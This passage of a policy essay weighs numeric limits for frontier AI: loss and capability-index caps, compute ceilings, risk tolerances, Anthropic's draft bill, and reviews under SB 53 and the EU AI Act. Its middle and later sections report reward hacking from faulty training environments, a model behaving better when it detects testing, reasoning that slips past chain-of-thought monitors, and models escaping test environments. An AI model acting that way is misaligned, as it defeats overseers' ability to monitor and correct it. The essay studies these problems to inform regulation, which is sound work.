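At the new rate, OpenAI could be inside the range by early spring 2027. This is only a straight-line projection from one model, but if it is even roughly right, there is very little time to negotiate an agreement.

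Whether the rate will last depends on what caused it. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on LessWrong, suggests that OpenAI struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem in early 2026. It could then apply two years of accumulated research at once and use computing power it had been unable to use well before. If so, the steep section reflects a backlog being cleared, and the pace should drop again. OpenAI's president had described the model released around the time of the bend in much the same way, which makes the explanation quite plausible. thezvi also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries the shape may be an artefact of the measurement, because the sample of code was small and OpenAI changed the way its models divide text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The change in tokens came well before 2026, though, so it can't easily explain the later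 bend.

According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, neither the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) nor METR's own index, which both measure what finished models can do, shows a matching break. In a research note of December 5, METR staff suggested that models also differ in how well they use long outputs, for instance to reason or check their work. OpenAI's models may have improved mostly in that way before 2026 and mostly in prediction since. METR presents this as a hypothesis. If it is right, the same fall in loss can bring a large or small gain in ability, depending on what else the developer improved that year.

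### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan's December 4 article, which revealed how little compute most Claude models used, was mainly a reply to Pachocki. Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but argued that it is a poor basis for a limit.

His best evidence comes from OpenAI's models, which Anthropic had scored on its internal version of the ECI. The table adds two invented limits, one forbidding a loss below 0.89 and the other an index score above 140.

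| Model | Log-perplexity | Index score | Loss limit of 0.89 | Index limit of 140 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | Allowed | Allowed |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | Allowed | Forbidden |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | Allowed | Forbidden |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | Forbidden | Allowed |

Any loss limit between 0.876 and 0.902 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was clearly more capable. The difference comes mostly from reinforcement learning, which loss doesn't measure, as with the three Claude Sonnet models that had the same loss but rising scores. A limit has to control the most a model can do, but Kaplan concluded that loss usually indicates the least it can do, not the most, as Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*.

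His next objection is that developers could game the limit. A developer could change how it lowers the learning rate at the end of pretraining, add a second training objective, or let the format of its training text drift away from that of the test text. Each change could make the measured loss worse while hardly affecting the model after reinforcement learning. No customer pays for low loss, so the developer loses almost nothing by making it worse. On an ordinary AI test, developers want a higher score, but under a limit they want to seem a little worse than they are, as the navies did.

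The most serious objection to the proposal is that if a limit stopped pretraining from improving, developers would probably take smaller, cheaper base models and put them through much heavier reinforcement learning. They could even slip some ordinary next-token prediction into that stage. Kaplan thinks heavy reinforcement learning is the more dangerous route. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments, each with its own way of scoring a model's attempts, and a mistake in one of them can teach the model to seek high scores instead of doing the task. Some recent alignment incidents at the company were linked to faulty environments.

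He supports this with scores from automated audits, in which software looks for misaligned behaviour. Four Claude models had gone through the same later training on top of different base models, and a lower score is better:

| Model, from smallest base to largest | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

The evidence for this pattern is thin. It comes from only four models, all from one company, and Kaplan admits that Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to detect that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better for that reason. The audits also compare different base models after similar reinforcement learning, whereas his prediction is about the same base model after much more reinforcement learning.

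There is a serious counterargument, which Kaplan acknowledges. OpenAI has found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves a chain-of-thought monitor with less to read. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had also become somewhat harder to follow, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning when asked. This is why Pachocki wants to slow pretraining until better monitors exist. Kaplan answers that monitoring models improve along with the models they watch. That may be true, but a stronger monitor doesn't help much if the model no longer writes out its reasoning.

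### Comparing one company's loss with another's

A common limit also needs a unit that is comparable across companies, and loss per token isn't, because companies split text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which makes each token easier to predict and lowers Anthropic's loss per token.

Suppose two equally good models predict the same 6,000 characters of text, and the negative logarithms add up to 1,200 for each of them. One company's software divides the text into 1,500 tokens and the other's into 2,000:

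1,200 ÷ 1,500 = 0.80

1,200 ÷ 2,000 = 0.60

Under a limit of 0.70, only the company with shorter tokens would be in breach. Dividing by the number of characters fixes this, giving 0.20 for both companies. The arithmetic is simple, and OpenAI employees were quick to say that such an adjustment is easy.

Agreeing on which text to use for measuring loss is harder. OpenAI measured loss on its own code, while Anthropic used different data, which is one reason its figures are so much lower (0.225 for its newest internal model). Faisal notes that only the shapes of the two curves are comparable. A shared sample would have to be secret, or developers could study it and choose training data to suit. It would also have to cover many kinds of text, since a test made only of code would miss a model trained mainly on biology. An outside body could assemble such a sample, but each company would then have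 to let that body run its unreleased models, a sort of access that the nuclear powers took fourteen years to allow each other.

### The capability index as a limit

Kaplan would combine several measures. Developers would keep loss as an early warning, and the regime would also track a score for the finished model such as the ECI, results from direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside evaluators working inside the companies would check the figures. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested a further limit: a period, measured in days, during which a company wouldn't use a new internal model for AI research.

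The ECI has a clear advantage over loss because it counts gains from reinforcement learning, and a company can't easily lower its score without selling a worse product or lying about the results. That argument works best for models on sale, but the models that most worry both companies are internal ones that speed up research, which have no customers. Anthropic's strongest released model, Fable 5.2, scored 179.4 on the company's version of the index, while its internal models scored 181.8 in September and 186.3 in November. Under a limit of 180, Anthropic would have been in breach for months, even though no outsider had used the model responsible.

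Developers can estimate loss during pretraining and stop, but they can't know the final index score until the model exists, and by then someone could steal the model. The score also depends on how much the tester lets the model think, as AISI's experiments with token budgets showed, so a limit would have to specify a token budget as well as a score. Even the published comparison isn't quite fair, because Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal set-up and OpenAI's models in their public one. These problems don't rule out the ECI, but they would give a developer one point over the limit several grounds for disputing the result.

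### Whether a limit open to gaming is worth having

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, examined a simple numeric limit: for at least a few months, companies would agree not to train models with a lower loss than today's models. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) conclude that this would be good, but not as good as some alternatives.

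Developers could game a limit based on test loss. For example, a model could remain very capable without using the letter Z. If its developer made it give every token containing a Z a probability of zero, a single Z in the test text would make its loss infinite, because the negative logarithm of a probability grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. This trick would be obvious, but subtler versions may exist. To detect them, auditors could read the training code and data, and could briefly retrain the model to bring out abilities the company had hidden. Some cases would remain unclear even to an honest auditor. For instance, a company might switch to predicting several tokens at once because the method is better, which would change the meaning of the old measure.

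They also worry about overhang, meaning progress that builds up unused. Researchers would keep finding better training methods while the limit stopped companies from using them in large training runs. If the limit lapsed, or someone stole the methods, capability could jump. Today's base models may also already be good enough for reinforcement learning alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, in which case a limit on loss would do little.

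Larsen and colleagues still favour the limit, for three reasons. A delay is useful even if some of the lost progress returns later, because it gives safety researchers more time before the most dangerous models arrive. Egregious cheating would probably come to light, and companies could then amend the rule. And an agreement about pretraining would give companies a structure to which they could add other limits. Larsen and colleagues would be much more enthusiastic if the agreement also restricted research on pretraining methods.

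Zach Stein-Perlman, who wants a slowdown, disagrees in a comment on Davidmanheim's post. He thinks a company could easily raise a model's loss while barely harming the abilities it cares about, and he prefers caps on compute or compulsory delays before companies use a model. Davidmanheim replies that most other plausible measures are easier to game, but thinks a limit on pretraining alone is not enough.

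The naval treaty gives some support to Larsen and colleagues. Cruisers 10 or 15% over the limit were still far smaller than they might have been without it, and the countries added another treaty eight years later. But the treaties ended once Japan no longer wanted them. Its withdrawal took effect at the end of 1936, and it then built battleships about twice the size of the old limit, which is roughly what happens when an overhang ends.

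### Ceilings on training compute

Some proposed treaties would cap compute directly, at between 10^24 and 10^27 operations. A 2025 draft agreement from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would ban training above 10^24 operations and require governments to monitor runs above 10^22. It would cap training that starts from an existing model at 10^23, a sensible response to the gains available from reinforcement learning. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, proposes ceilings of 10^27 operations for training and 10^20 operations per second for running a model. The second ceiling is the peak speed of about 100,000 of the chips in the earlier examples.

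The two ceilings differ by a factor of a thousand because they serve different aims. The lower one, 10^24 operations, is meant to stop general AI from advancing much at all. It would forbid anyone from repeating even the 2024 training run of DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. The higher one, 10^27, would allow nearly every model now on the market. If Kaplan is right that a company may be able to stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26, the higher ceiling would mostly restrain the developers who use compute least efficiently.

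Better algorithms erode a ceiling just as they erode a reporting threshold, but the consequences are worse. If efficiency grows sixfold a year, then after three years a run of 10^24 operations does what once took

10^24 × 6^3 ≈ 2.2 × 10^26.

Such models would be lawful even in a country that had relied on the ceiling to prevent them. The institute's draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods and allows the ceiling to be lowered. Restricting research is much more intrusive than counting operations, and governments would find it very hard to verify.

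Compute does have one great strength for a treaty, which is that it takes equipment and time. The draft would require countries to register and monitor any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Someone who secretly ran 16 such chips at 40% of a peak speed of 10^15 would need

10^24 ÷ (16 × 0.4 × 10^15) ≈ 1.6 × 10^8 seconds,

or about five years, to reach the ceiling. A cheat would need a much bigger site, and inspectors could look for that. This makes a low ceiling easier to enforce than a high one in one respect, since the gap between what people may own privately and what they may not train can be wide. But a government would have to accept inspectors in its data centres, and 10^24 operations cost only about $1.4 million in rented chips at the prices used earlier. A lot of people could afford to try.

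### A billion dollars or 50 casualties

Anthropic's draft federal bill, which Politico published in October 2026, would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) adds that the threat would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the AI going beyond human control. The casualty and damage thresholds match those in California's law.

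California uses these two thresholds to define the risks that developers must assess and report. The draft would use them to decide whether a model could go on sale, which is a much more consequential use. Although the thresholds look exact, the result would depend on the words "foreseeable" and "imminent", because the government would seek a block before there was any harm to count. A model with a 1% chance of helping to kill a million people within two years is much more alarming than one that is certain to cause $1.1 billion of damage next week, yet the second meets the test more easily.

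The procedure would make the test even harder to meet. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court for an order and prove its case. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that the court would decide "without deference" to the department or to the independent evaluators. The court would have to weigh how blocking the model would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the bill doesn't tell the court to weigh the harm from not blocking it.

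Much of the AI safety community reacted angrily to Anthropic's leaked AI bill. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, describes complaints that the bill was weaker than the bipartisan FRONTIER Act and would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Evaluators could certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expected them to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding checks. The bill would also override some state laws and bar any other agency or official from suspending a model. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, writes that Anthropic, known for promoting safety, was suddenly on the defensive.

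Within days, Anthropic conceded that its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. Hashim praises the draft's provisions on security, models that escape containment and automated AI research. But he calls the draft remarkably rigid because the department could never set standards for what counts as a safe model. If state laws no longer applied, only Congress could change the test.

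There is an argument for a demanding test, since a power to block a company's product is open to abuse and Anthropic was in a legal fight with the Pentagon when it wrote the draft. But a test can require a large amount of harm without also requiring a high degree of certainty. A drafter could keep the threshold of 50 casualties and replace "imminent" with a stated probability, so that the court would at least know what the department had to prove.

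### Numeric risk tolerances

A numeric risk tolerance sets the largest acceptable chance of a given harm, as the American nuclear safety goals do for people living near a reactor. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung call this the most principled kind of threshold, because it refers directly to what people care about, but also the hardest to evaluate reliably. They recommend that companies use risk tolerances to help set capability triggers, and rely mainly on those triggers for decisions.

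To see the difficulty, suppose a law forbids releasing any model with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of enabling a mass-casualty biological attack. An assessor multiplies three estimates: how many groups will seriously try each year, the chance that a group gets useful help past the model's safeguards, and the chance that this help turns a failure into a successful attack.

| Estimate | Optimistic | Middle | Pessimistic |
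|---|---|---|---|
| Groups that try each year | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Chance of getting past the safeguards | 0.5% | 1% | 3% |
| Chance that the help is decisive | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1% |
| Yearly risk | 1 in 100,000 | 8 in 100,000 | 300 in 100,000 |

The legal limit on risk is 10 in 100,000. The optimist puts the model's risk at a tenth of that limit, and the pessimist puts it at thirty times the limit. Each of their inputs is within a factor of five of the middle estimate, but these differences multiply to produce the large gap in their results.

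An assessor who takes the middle estimate would allow the release, since 8 is less than 10. But suppose she gives the pessimist just a 1% chance of being right and the middle estimate the other 99%. The average risk is then

0.99 × 8 + 0.01 × 300 ≈ 10.9 in 100,000,

which is over the limit. So the law would have to say whether it means the most likely figure or the average, and the choice can matter more than whether the tolerance is 10 or 20. The nuclear regulator chose averages. It had records of failed pumps and valves from which to calculate them, and an AI assessor has nothing similar for the bottom two inputs except tests of safeguards and the opinions of biologists.

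A developer that prepares its own estimate could pass by lowering each input. Starting from the pessimist's figures, it would have to justify reducing each one by a factor of about 3.2, because 3.2 × 3.2 × 3.2 ≈ 33 and 300 ÷ 33 ≈ 9. No single change would look outrageous to a reviewer. A regulator could make this harder by setting some inputs itself, such as the number of groups that will try, and by requiring the developer to assume that safeguards fail as often as independent testers can make them fail.

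## Checking whether the rule still serves its purpose

A compute threshold may prevent no harm even if it is up to date and developers report their compute honestly under careful counting rules. Conversely, English hospitals openly gamed a limit on waiting times, yet the limit seems to have saved lives.

### England's four-hour target

In 2000, the British government announced that emergency departments in England would have to admit, discharge or transfer patients within four hours of arrival. It applied the target in full from 2004. Hospitals had to meet it for 98% of patients, which the government cut to 95% in 2010. Managers who kept missing the target were likely to lose their jobs. By 2011, a hospital that missed it in a given week paid about $300 for every late patient, more than twice what it earned from an average patient.

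Official figures showed that the share of patients who spent more than four hours in the department fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% by the spring of 2004. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, doubted these figures. In 2004–05 hospitals reported that they had met the limit for 96% of patients, but only 77% of patients in a survey reported being out within four hours. Patients may misremember how long they waited, but bad memory seems unlikely to explain the whole gap of 19 percentage points.

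Bevan and Hood also collected evidence of how hospitals met the target. Departures peaked at the four-hour mark. Some hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled planned operations while officials were measuring performance. Others left patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of dealing with the patients in time. A related target gave hospitals 12 hours to find an emergency patient a bed, and some responded by putting trolleys in hallways and calling them beds.

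Nobody systematically audited the figures, most of which came from the hospitals themselves. Evidence of gaming emerged largely by chance, in inquiries into other matters. Bevan and Hood call this lack of auditing the "audit hole" and point out that it suited ministers, who wanted good figures too. They conclude that nobody knew how much of the improvement was real.

### What happened to the patients

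Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, looked at deaths instead. They linked records of 24.7 million visits to 184 emergency departments between April 2011 and March 2013 to the national register of deaths. The records show a very large spike in departures just before the four-hour mark, which does not appear in data from a large American hospital.

The whole country had the same target, and there were no good records from before it, so the researchers had no comparison group. They built one with the bunching method that economists used on French firms and Japanese cars, assuming that the target changed nothing for patients who left within three hours or after about six hours and forty minutes. They estimated that the target shortened waits by 21 minutes on average for the patients it affected, and by 59 minutes for those whose waits it cut from over four hours to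 under four.

Comparing death rates is harder, because patients who wait a long time differ from those who don't. Hurrying some of them out before four hours changes the mix of patients in that group even if it does nothing for anyone's health. So the researchers first worked out the death rate that the new mix alone would produce. Suppose, with invented figures, that 80% of the patients leaving between three and four hours would have left then anyway and have a death rate of 2%, while the other 20% would have stayed longer and have a death rate of 3%. The expected rate is

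0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 3% = 2.2%.

If only 1.9% actually die, deaths are about 14% lower than the mix can explain.

The study found 14% fewer deaths within 30 days among affected patients. After a year the reduction was 3%, partly because more of these patients would have died by then anyway. The published version, *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2023), gives the same figures for waiting times and 30-day deaths.

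The result holds only if hospitals didn't choose healthier patients to hurry. The researchers checked this using characteristics that treatment can't change, such as age. The average age of patients leaving before four hours was close to what the new mix of patients predicted, which is reassuring but doesn't rule out differences that aren't in the records. They also looked for false entries by checking whether recorded times ended in some digits suspiciously often, and estimated that hospitals had miscoded fewer than 1% of times. That check wouldn't detect a patient kept in an ambulance before the clock started.

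Some of the distortion was real and expensive. Doctors ordered more tests and admitted more patients, many of whom then received hardly any treatment on the ward. Doctors seem to have admitted them to end the recorded wait, and these admissions raised government payments for inpatient care by about 5%. But the extra admissions don't explain the fall in deaths, and shorter waits are the more likely cause. The effects on deaths and waits both varied with how ill patients were. Crowding on the wards strongly affected how many extra patients doctors admitted, but it didn't change the effect on deaths.

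The study leaves out any harm to people whose operations hospitals cancelled, and any benefit from the staff and software that hospitals had already added. Still, it is good evidence that a target can distort behaviour and help people at the same time, because hospitals had many ways to cheat but their most common response was apparently to see people sooner.

Another English hospital target had much worse results. A large hospital met its limit on waits for new eye appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target didn't cover. At least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result. Both hospital targets led to gaming, so evidence of gaming isn't enough to condemn a rule without also checking what happened to the people it was meant to help.

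### Four signs of drift

Bevan and Hood list four things that may have happened when an organisation reports that it has met a target. All may be well. The organisation may have neglected whatever the target doesn't measure. It may have followed the target in a way that defeats its purpose, or it may have falsified the figures. The reported number is the same in all four cases, so a regulator needs other evidence to detect whether the target has stopped serving its purpose.

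Bunching shows that people are responding to the threshold, but not whether their response does harm. A regulator can check this roughly as was done with the hospital records, by comparing outcomes for the cases that moved. If a developer planned a training run of 1.1 × 10^26 operations and stopped at 9.5 × 10^25, outside testers could compare the resulting model with models slightly above the threshold. If it is just as good at designing pathogens, it has escaped the rule without becoming any safer. If it is clearly weaker, the threshold has limited a dangerous capability, even though the developer stopped early to avoid paperwork.

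*A weakening link between the number and the outcome* is more serious. England's health service also gave hospitals overall star ratings, and a 2004 study found no relationship between a hospital's stars and the quality of its adult intensive care. For a compute threshold, a regulator could give a group of models the same tests of dangerous abilities every year and compare every pair. Suppose there are five models, which make ten pairs, and the model with more training compute scores higher in nine pairs one year but in six pairs two years later. Guessing would get about five right, so compute has become nearly useless for ranking these models.

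The regulator has to test models well below the threshold too. If it tests only models slightly above 10^26, their compute will be so similar that the link between compute and test results looks weak, even if it is strong across the whole range. The tests can also stop being useful before the threshold does. Gasser and colleagues suggest watching for sudden jumps to near-perfect scores, shrinking differences among the best systems, test questions that have leaked into training data, and gains on tests that don't show up in real use. They propose that a standing body check whether each measure still tracks its intended risk.

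Incidents below the threshold are the most direct evidence that a rule misses some risks, but the law may not require anyone to report them. Under SB 53, a company that has never started a training run above 10^26 operations has no duty to report a serious incident. A state that relied on the required reports would learn only of incidents at frontier developers and might wrongly conclude that the threshold was in the right place. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's report on implementing SB 53, lists getting the government enough information about serious incidents among California's remaining tasks. The Governor of California also recommended wider incident reporting in November, after dozens of cases in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside systems.

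Raw counts of incidents can also mislead. Suppose 24 models above the threshold cause six serious incidents in a year, and 53 models just below it cause four. That is one incident for every 4 models above the threshold and one for every 13 below, which seems to support the threshold. But if the models above it handle ten times as many requests in total, the models below it cause more than six times as many incidents per request. A regulator needs both the per-model and per-request rates, because one very capable model can do great harm in a single use.

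Compliance work that changes no decision is the easiest sign to overlook that a rule no longer serves its purpose, since all the documents arrive on time. For each model, a regulator can ask the developer whether testing led it to delay the release, add a safeguard, restrict access or drop the project, and then check whether the testing came before the decision. If a company fixed its release date in March and began the risk assessment in April, the assessment probably had little effect on the release.

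Assessments may be useful even if a run of them changes nothing, because developers who know a test is coming may fix problems beforehand. Internal records should show these fixes, such as a safeguard that engineers added after an early trial. If there are no such records for ten models in a row, either the threshold applies to harmless models or the company is treating the assessments as paperwork. Having outside testers retest a few of the models would help show which.

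### Writing the purpose into the law

A *purpose clause* states, in the law itself, what a rule is for. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* recommends clear purpose clauses, along with fewer proxies and frequent reviews. These clauses help most when a rule's wording is unclear. For example, SB 53 doesn't specify whether compute spent on private synthetic data counts toward its compute threshold. If the law stated that the threshold is meant to identify the most capable models, a court would have a reason to count that compute, since it makes the model more capable.

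A purpose clause has much less effect when the text is clear. The court that exempted the Rio mp3 player from American copyright rules followed the plain words of the statute, even though a Senate report had explained its purpose and the court acknowledged that the decision would "effectively eviscerate the Act". No statement of purpose would let a judge treat 8 × 10^25 as more than 10^26.

An *anti-avoidance rule* can go further by letting officials disregard an arrangement whose main purpose is to escape the law. Such rules are common in tax law. An American statute from 2010 denies tax benefits to certain transactions unless they both meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position apart from tax and have a substantial purpose other than saving tax. Britain's 2013 rule covers arrangements that nobody could reasonably regard as a reasonable course of action.

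An anti-avoidance rule for compute might count several training runs as one if the developer had no substantial technical or commercial reason to separate them. This would cover a company that has an affiliate do the last tenth of the training, but not one that finds a method needing 10% less compute, since saving millions of dollars on chips is a substantial commercial reason. Many cases would be less clear, and officials would have to judge motives from emails and planning documents. The rule also can't fix an outdated threshold, because models that are below the threshold for legitimate reasons would remain below it.

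*Retrospective review* deals with that problem by having someone compare a rule's results with its aims after it has been in force. SB 53 has a review clause, but it is weaker than the one in an earlier draft. According to the California State Assembly analysis, legislators removed the attorney general's power to change by regulation which developers the law covers. They replaced it with yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology, which legislators can ignore. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an official list of reports due, already has deadlines up to January 2039, so the reviews should at least continue after people lose interest.

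### A number that can be overruled

The European Union's AI Act has the most developed alternative to a fixed cutoff. A model that crosses the Act's threshold of 10^25 operations is only presumed to pose systemic risk.

A developer above the threshold must notify the European Commission and can submit substantiated arguments that its model, exceptionally, doesn't pose systemic risk. If the Commission isn't persuaded, the heavier duties apply. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. As *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains, the Commission must consider seven criteria, including the number of parameters, the training data, test results and the number of users. Under one criterion, the Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the European market once it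 has at least 10,000 registered business users there. A developer can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation, but not until six months after the decision.

A fixed threshold of 10^25 operations can cover a harmless model and miss a dangerous one. For example, a university consortium might use 2 × 10^25 operations to train a model for the smaller European languages, with old methods and mediocre results. A start-up might use only 6 × 10^24 to train a model that learned from a stronger one and is excellent at finding security holes. Under the EU AI Act, the consortium can present its poor test results to argue that its model doesn't pose systemic risk, and the Commission can designate the start-up's model as one that does.

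These powers work well only when the evidence is good. Evidence is often as uncertain as the result of Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4, in which the model's help might have made plans for a biological weapon anywhere from 1.3 to 6.3 times better. A developer would struggle to use such a result to show that a model above the threshold is safe, and the Commission would struggle to use it to show that a model below the threshold is dangerous. Either way, the model would probably stay on the side where its compute count had put it. Because the threshold still decides doubtful cases, it needs updating almost as much as a fixed threshold does.

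Discretion also makes the law less predictable. A start-up at 6 × 10^24 operations can't be sure that the heavier duties won't apply to it, and an investor may ask what would happen if they did. If complying would cost €4 million and the company puts the chance of designation at 5%, the expected cost is €200,000, but a cautious company might spend much more on preparing. Large developers can also afford better lawyers to argue for an exemption, which brings back the private lobbying that a fixed threshold is meant to prevent.

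The Commission needs staff for these decisions too. Kumar and Manning's median forecasts imply about 32 new models above 10^25 in 2026. If a third of their developers tried to rebut the presumption and each case took one official six months, the work would occupy five or six people full-time for a year, not counting any search for dangerous models below the threshold.

The Act's procedure limits the unfairness somewhat. Montana's Supreme Court objected to punishing drivers for breaking a limit nobody could state in advance, whereas a developer below the EU threshold learns of a designation before the heavier duties apply. The Commission must also publish and update a list of systemic-risk models. If it also published its reasons for each exemption and designation, later developers could predict its decisions better, and outsiders could check whether it treats similar models alike.

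### A review plan for a threshold of 10^26

According to *Trust but Verify*, deciding which companies SB 53 should cover is one of the early choices that will shape California's approach for years. The law specifies which definitions the Department of Technology must review and what it must consider, but not which measurements to make. The plan below is one way to fill that gap.

| Data to request each year | Source | What it would help to detect |
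|---|---|---|
| Planned and final training compute, itemised by stage | Developers of models above 10^25 | Bunching, and work moved to stages that don't count |
| Results on one set of tests for dangerous abilities | Outside testers | A weakening link between compute and danger |
| Serious incidents, with the model's compute and amount of use | Developers, customers and victims | Harm from models below the threshold |
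| Decisions that changed because of an assessment | Developers the law covers | Compliance work that changes nothing |
| Concerns raised by employees | The attorney general | Problems that companies haven't reported |

*Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, as reproduced by Public.Law, requires the attorney general to publish an anonymised summary of employees' reports every year from January 2027.

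The first item would need a new law, since SB 53 puts no duties on a company that has never started a training run above 10^26 operations. Testers don't need a new law for models on public sale, because they can buy access, as researchers paid to use Volkswagen's cars. They should test models that perform surprisingly well and some chosen at random. The threshold should stay public, but testers should keep their choice of models secret until testing starts. Bevan and Hood recommend unpredictable checks like these, and compare them to speed cameras that drivers know about but that may or may not be switched on.

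The most important yearly comparison is how many models at each level of compute reach a level of danger the department defined beforehand. The table gives three invented results.

| Training compute | Result A | Result B | Result C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10^25 (random sample) | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| 10^25 to 10^26 | 9 of 60 | 0 of 60 | 12 of 60 |
| 10^26 to 10^27 | 10 of 25 | 0 of 25 | 5 of 25 |
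| Above 10^27 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Recommendation | Lower to 10^25 | Consider raising | Replace |

In result A, 9 of the 23 dangerous models are below the threshold. Lowering it to 10^25 would cover them, but also 51 harmless ones. If testing costs $1 million a model, testing these 60 additional models would cost $60 million a year, or about $6.7 million for each dangerous model found. That is cheap compared with a catastrophe that costs $1 billion.

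Result B suggests that the threshold is too low, but it is weaker evidence than it appears. If testers find no dangerous models among 25, the true rate of dangerous models could still be as high as about 12% (3 ÷ 25, a standard approximation for 95% confidence). The testers may also have used too little compute to reveal what the models can do. If the department raised the threshold by mistake, the error would be hard to notice, because nobody would have to test the exempted models again. The department should therefore recommend a higher threshold only after getting the same result in two or three consecutive years, with generous token budgets. One year of clear results should be enough to recommend a lower threshold.

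In result C, a fifth of the models at every level of compute are dangerous. No compute threshold would separate them from the rest, so moving it would only change how many models the law covers. If the 40 models sampled from below 10^25 came from a population of 400, about 80 of those 400 would be dangerous. With this result, the department would have to recommend either a different trigger, such as test results, or a presumption with a power to designate models, like the EU's.

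The other data can change what these results mean. If most of the nine dangerous models in result A came from developers who had planned to exceed 10^26 and moved work into synthetic data, better counting rules might be enough, and a lower threshold would burden other companies for little gain. If the developers had instead found better methods, new counting rules wouldn't help.

A count of covered models helps the department plan staffing. In October 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported outside estimates that only a few models exceeded 10^26. If that number grows to 30 within a year or two, the department will need more staff, but the increase alone is no reason to raise the threshold.

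The department should publish its definition of danger and the results that would lead to each recommendation before it collects any data. Otherwise companies and officials will argue about what counts as a bad result after they know whom it would affect. It should also leave the testing to people who don't have to defend the current number. Bevan and Hood note that in the Soviet Union the officials who supervised factories depended on the same production figures as the factory managers, and so tended to ignore cheating or even encourage it.

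A year is a long time between reviews when capabilities change this quickly. One serious incident involving a model below the 10^26 threshold should lead to an extra review within weeks. Reviewers should first ask whether the law's duties would have made any difference if they had applied to the model. If the developer had already done the tests the law requires and missed the problem, lowering the threshold wouldn't have prevented the incident, and the tests need to change instead.
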